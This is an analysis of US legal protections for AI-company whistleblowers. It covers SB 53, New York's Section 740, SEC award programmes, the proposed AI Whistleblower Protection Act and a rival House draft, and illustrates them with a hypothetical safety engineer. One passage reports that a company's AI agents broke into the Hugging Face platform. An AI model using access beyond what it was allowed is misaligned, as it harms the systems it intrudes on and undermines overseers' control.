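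The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The engineer expects tens of millions, so her concern doesn't qualify unless an attack could also hurt enough people, for example by shutting down hospitals. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs each step might not count. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger is this great, but she would have to estimate the damage from an attack that hasn't happened, and she could lose her job if a court later found her estimate unreasonable.

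SB 53 also limits protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably qualifies because she tests models for danger, but a colleague who works on the user interface and happens to see the same results probably does not, however serious the danger.

An AI employee would be better off in New York, where Section 740 of the Labor Law protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. The statute sets no minimum number of victims, applies to every industry and covers former employees and many independent contractors. New York also opened a reporting portal in 2026, but this did not change whom the statute protects.

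The New York law fits awkwardly with Kohn's advice. Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a chance to correct the problem, which means giving up some secrecy. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and cases where the employee reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. The engineer could try to rely on an exception, but she would be safer telling her supervisor first.

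### Telling an outside group

All of these laws limit who may receive a protected report, which matters in cases like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

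The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with people at other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers say in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

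Twenty House Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to Altman on October 29. They may be whistleblowers in the everyday sense, but METR and Redwood are not government agencies, so telling either of them about a danger is not a protected disclosure under SB 53, and the federal trade-secret immunity does not cover it. If the researchers had taken the same concerns to California's attorney general, SB 53 could have barred OpenAI from firing them for it, provided the danger met the law's threshold.

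They may still have a claim if they had warned their managers about a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. OpenAI would presumably give the outside contacts as its reason. The public accounts don't settle whether the reason was a warning or those contacts.

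Motive is often the hardest thing to prove in such cases. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Kohn argues that a report the employer never finds out about avoids this kind of dispute.

The law protects employees who take a warning to government officials, but generally not those who consult outside experts, who are more likely to understand it. A specialist at METR or Redwood may be able to judge whether a safety test was adequate, whereas an SEC lawyer probably can't. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* itself notes that few technically qualified people work in government agencies.

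### A slower and less generous SEC

Even an employee with evidence of securities fraud now has less reason to count on the SEC. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the agency has put less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17. As of March 2026 the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership, although it had set up a unit for emerging technologies and made AI an examination priority. Debevoise suggests that closer scrutiny of claims may partly explain the steep fall in awards up to fiscal 2025, though the burst of award orders in September 2026 may mark a recovery.

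Successful whistleblowers can also wait a long time for their money. Whistleblower Network News complains that the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) both pay late, and that many of those waiting have lost their careers. It cites an average delay of more than ten years, but only for the IRS.

This weakens the financial side of Kohn's strategy, though it doesn't change an employee's legal right to report anonymously or to sue over retaliation under Dodd-Frank. Lawyers who work for a share of the award have less reason to take an uncertain case when awards are small or slow, and an employee needs a lawyer to claim an award anonymously. The Justice Department has run its own award program since 2024, but it pays for information about crimes, so it would not help the engineer either.

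Slow enforcement is a particular problem when the danger comes from a model about to be released. The SEC usually investigates after investors have been misled, and its cases can take years. Debevoise warns companies that the time limit for fraud cases will outlast the current administration. A report filed now could therefore still lead to a penalty and an award under a later administration, but by then the engineer's company would have released the model.

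## The federal law Kohn supports

No federal law clearly protects a private employee, such as the engineer, who warns of a danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025, would forbid retaliation against people who report AI dangers, security failures or violations of law. Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the bill. The Institute for Law & AI credits the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping convince lawmakers that a new law was necessary.

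### Kohn's argument

Kohn backed the bill the same day. In Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Bipartisan AI Whistleblower Bill Introduced in Congress* (2025), he objects to companies "rushing to place unsafe technology into the markets" to beat competitors, at the expense of national security. He calls insiders like the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter "the heart and soul of accountability". In June, speaking for the National Whistleblower Center, he called the bill "a turning point" in making AI companies accountable, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

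Kohn argues that competition gives companies a reason to overlook dangers, while their employees are in a position to see them first. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* adds some evidence from civil fraud cases, where whistleblower tips accounted for around 70 percent of the money the government recovered from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. That is good evidence that insiders expose fraud, but it applies only partly to AI. Fraud whistleblowers can often earn a share of the money, and an investigator can check a false invoice more easily than a prediction that criminals will misuse a model.

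Kohn's firm and center also argue that workers in other hazardous industries already have such protection. In *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the center, Smulison compares AI with nuclear energy and aviation. The comparison is fair on retaliation, but those industries also have a safety regulator to receive reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. A worker who reports a cracked part to either agency reaches specialists who can enforce binding safety rules.

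AI has no federal safety agency of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of the most advanced new models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not create a regulator or require anyone to investigate a report. The engineer could take her test results to the Attorney General, but there might be no law to enforce. Even so, Congress can't easily write rules for dangers it doesn't know about, and Grassley defends the bill partly as helping Congress keep up with the industry.

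### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for work, so it covers private companies of any size. It also covers employers that don't develop AI, and could protect a nurse who reports a hospital's dangerous diagnostic model. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". That exception could cause disputes as companies build powerful models into office software.

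One of the two types of problem an employee can report is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". An unlocked server that holds a leading model would qualify. The engineer's discovery that a user can trick a model into carrying out a cyberattack would not, because the user doesn't acquire the model.

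An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second half of this definition could help the engineer. Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees. In a 2010 case under that law, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount, so the engineer would not have to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

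She would not have to prove that the danger exists, only that she reasonably believed it did. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees need only act in good faith. Luskin was an analyst at Kohn's firm, according to Schweller (2025) in *Advocate Details Impact of Bipartisan AI Whistleblower Bill for Tech Works*, and the firm describes the standard similarly. But the bill's text requires more than good faith, because an honest but far-fetched fear would not be a reasonable belief.

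The words "failure to appropriately respond" are the weakest part of the definition. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete those words. They argue that federal whistleblower law has no precedent for the phrase, that the bill doesn't define it, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. The engineer's company would point to the protections it added before the release. She would answer that she reasonably believed they were inadequate because she had found them easy to get around. The reasonable-belief standard therefore reduces the burden that Gitau and colleagues describe, but she would still have to defend her judgment of both the danger and the company's response.

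The phrase also creates a problem for the first person to notice a danger. If nobody has told management, the company can argue that it hasn't yet failed to respond, so a first warning to a supervisor might not qualify, even though companies ask for this kind of early internal report. Deleting the phrase would solve both problems.

### Reporting and retaliation

The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else working for the employer who seems to have the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It also protects people who testify or assist in a government investigation. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it would protect the engineer if she told only her manager, as long as her warning met the definition.

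The law Kohn supports does not protect statements to the press, the public or outside researchers. An outside evaluator the company hired to investigate might count as someone "working for the employer", but relying on that would be risky for an employee. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure where official channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent. They acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States.

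An employer could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone because of a protected report. The ban would also cover the terms of "post-employment", which matters because former AI lab employees may still hold company equity.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, he or she could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. The bill adopts the procedure and rules of proof of the aviation whistleblower law, which divide the burden of proof between employee and employer as SB 53 does.

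The employee would first have to file a complaint with the Labor Department. The aviation law allows only 90 days for that, and S. 1792 doesn't set a longer period. The employee would then have six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from learning the key facts. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever is later, with a limit of ten years. Kohn's firm praises the long period for giving whistleblowers time to find a new job before they sue. But someone who waited to find a new job before filing the complaint could lose the claim, as Paul Somers did under Sarbanes-Oxley.

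An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Kohn's firm argues that double back pay serves the purpose of punitive damages without the heavy burden of proof they require. How much it deters retaliation would depend on how long the employee is out of work and whether lost pay includes equity.

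Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If such an engineer were out of work for six months, doubling only the cash part of the lost pay would give roughly $240,000 to $312,000, while doubling all of it would give $557,000. Either sum would help the engineer but would matter little to a company with billions in revenue. Gitau and colleagues therefore want fines for retaliation of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

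Finally, under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and no employer could force an employee into arbitration before the employee could seek relief. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Kohn's audience at National Whistleblower Day in 2025 why the bill was needed. According to the firm's article, he and his wife had wanted to know whether they were "actually legally in the clear", apart from any question of money.

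### No awards

Kohn has promoted whistleblower awards for much of his career, but S. 1792 offers none. His firm explains that Congress usually creates awards when it passes standards for a whole industry, and it has not yet passed such standards for AI. Funding is also an obstacle, because lawbreakers' penalties pay for the SEC's awards and the engineer's company has broken no law.

Kohn's support for the bill is therefore consistent with his support for awards, though the bill encourages reports less than the programs he usually praises. It would also do little to protect the anonymity he recommends, because it creates no confidential reporting channel and employees who sue over retaliation normally have to do so openly. The bill would be a fallback for employees whose employers have found out about their reports. It would still bring business to whistleblower lawyers, since a company that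 lost would have to pay the employee's reasonable legal fees. An employee with evidence that investors were misled could still seek an SEC award.

### Gaps in the bill

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest of the current proposals but find three gaps. First, it helps only after someone has spoken up. A company could not use an NDA to defeat a protected whistleblower's rights, but it would face no penalty for making staff sign one that seemed to forbid reporting. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when unenforceable.

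The omission is surprising in a bill Kohn supports, because his complaint against OpenAI relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which covers contracts that impede reports even if no one has tried to report. His firm writes that the bill would prevent employers from using contracts to get around whistleblower law. The bill would do so when a contract reaches a court, but not when the contract keeps an employee from reporting at all. The SEC can still act against agreements broad enough to block reports of securities violations, so the omission matters most for contracts that allow those reports but forbid others. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a ban on impeding reports, modeled on the SEC rule.

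The second gap concerns outsiders who test models, such as unpaid academics and staff of independent evaluation groups. Suppose an evaluator reports that a laboratory has published only its favorable test results. The bill would stop the evaluator's employer from retaliating, but the laboratory could cut off access to its models because it doesn't pay the evaluator. A freelance tester paid by the laboratory would be protected as a contractor. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Companies need to be able to revoke access when testers break reasonable rules, and a ban on retaliation would still allow that.

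The third gap is equity. The ban on discrimination "in any other manner" could cover a company taking back an employee's shares, and Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows the employee to recover vested equity. Recovery of unvested equity is less certain, since some courts have treated its value as speculative. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. Gitau and colleagues also note that many AI employees hold visas that depend on their employer, so they could lose the right to stay in the country if dismissed.

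AI companies have reason to worry about the bill too. A report about a weak safeguard or poor security may include details that would help someone defeat the safeguard or steal from the company. S. 1792 would protect only reports made within the company or to the government, but it would let an employee take such details to any member of Congress, and it sets no rules for handling them securely.

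The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which reassures companies somewhat but leaves the engineer at legal risk. Her company could argue that handing over the test results was unlawful, because the federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law and S. 1792 does not amend it. Congress could address both concerns by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers and requiring a secure channel for sensitive files.

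### A defense bill and a rival draft

The U.S. Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. More than 20 public interest groups urged Congress in a June 10, 2025, letter to pass the legislation, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. In 2026, Smulison described both bills as still pending. They will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

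In June 2026 Grassley and Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass. As of August, they reported no vote on the amendment. The amendment would become law only if it stayed in the final text that both chambers approve.

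In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a rival discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the remedies and the bar on waivers, and likewise offers no awards. But it drops the security vulnerability category and defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law.

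The draft may still protect warnings about lawful dangers through a cross-reference. It covers disclosures "under" two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If that protection applies to private employees, the engineer would not have to show that her company had failed to respond appropriately, as she would under S. 1792. A company could reply that those paragraphs concern only government workers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office mentions only reports of violations of "federal AI law", which supports the narrower reading.

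The draft would do more than S. 1792 to give employees laws they could cite and an agency that would take their reports. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to a center in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. An employee whose company broke its own framework could then report a violation of federal law. But the engineer's company followed its published rules, so her protection would still depend on the cross-reference.

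### The price of a federal standard

The Great American AI Act would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This override of state law, known as preemption, would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's sponsors argue that AI risks cross state lines and that protection should not depend on where someone lives, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed S. 1792, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms.

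Whistleblower advocates had opposed such a bargain before the draft appeared. In a December 2025 coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they supported S. 1792 but insisted that federal whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption". They argued that states should keep their authority until Congress passed comprehensive AI safety legislation. The draft partly addresses this objection, because it would replace the state laws it overrides with federal safety duties.

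The draft could still leave whistleblowers with less protection. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, lists California's frontier safety law among those the draft would "federalize" and names whistleblower protection as a standard that belongs at the federal level. Employees could therefore lose SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic dangers and get a federal section that may protect only reports of legal violations. New York's Section 740 would probably remain in force because the draft exempts laws of general applicability.

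ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expect the draft to fail in committee or in the House because some companies and members of Congress oppose it. S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so passing it alone would add federal protection without removing any that states already provide.
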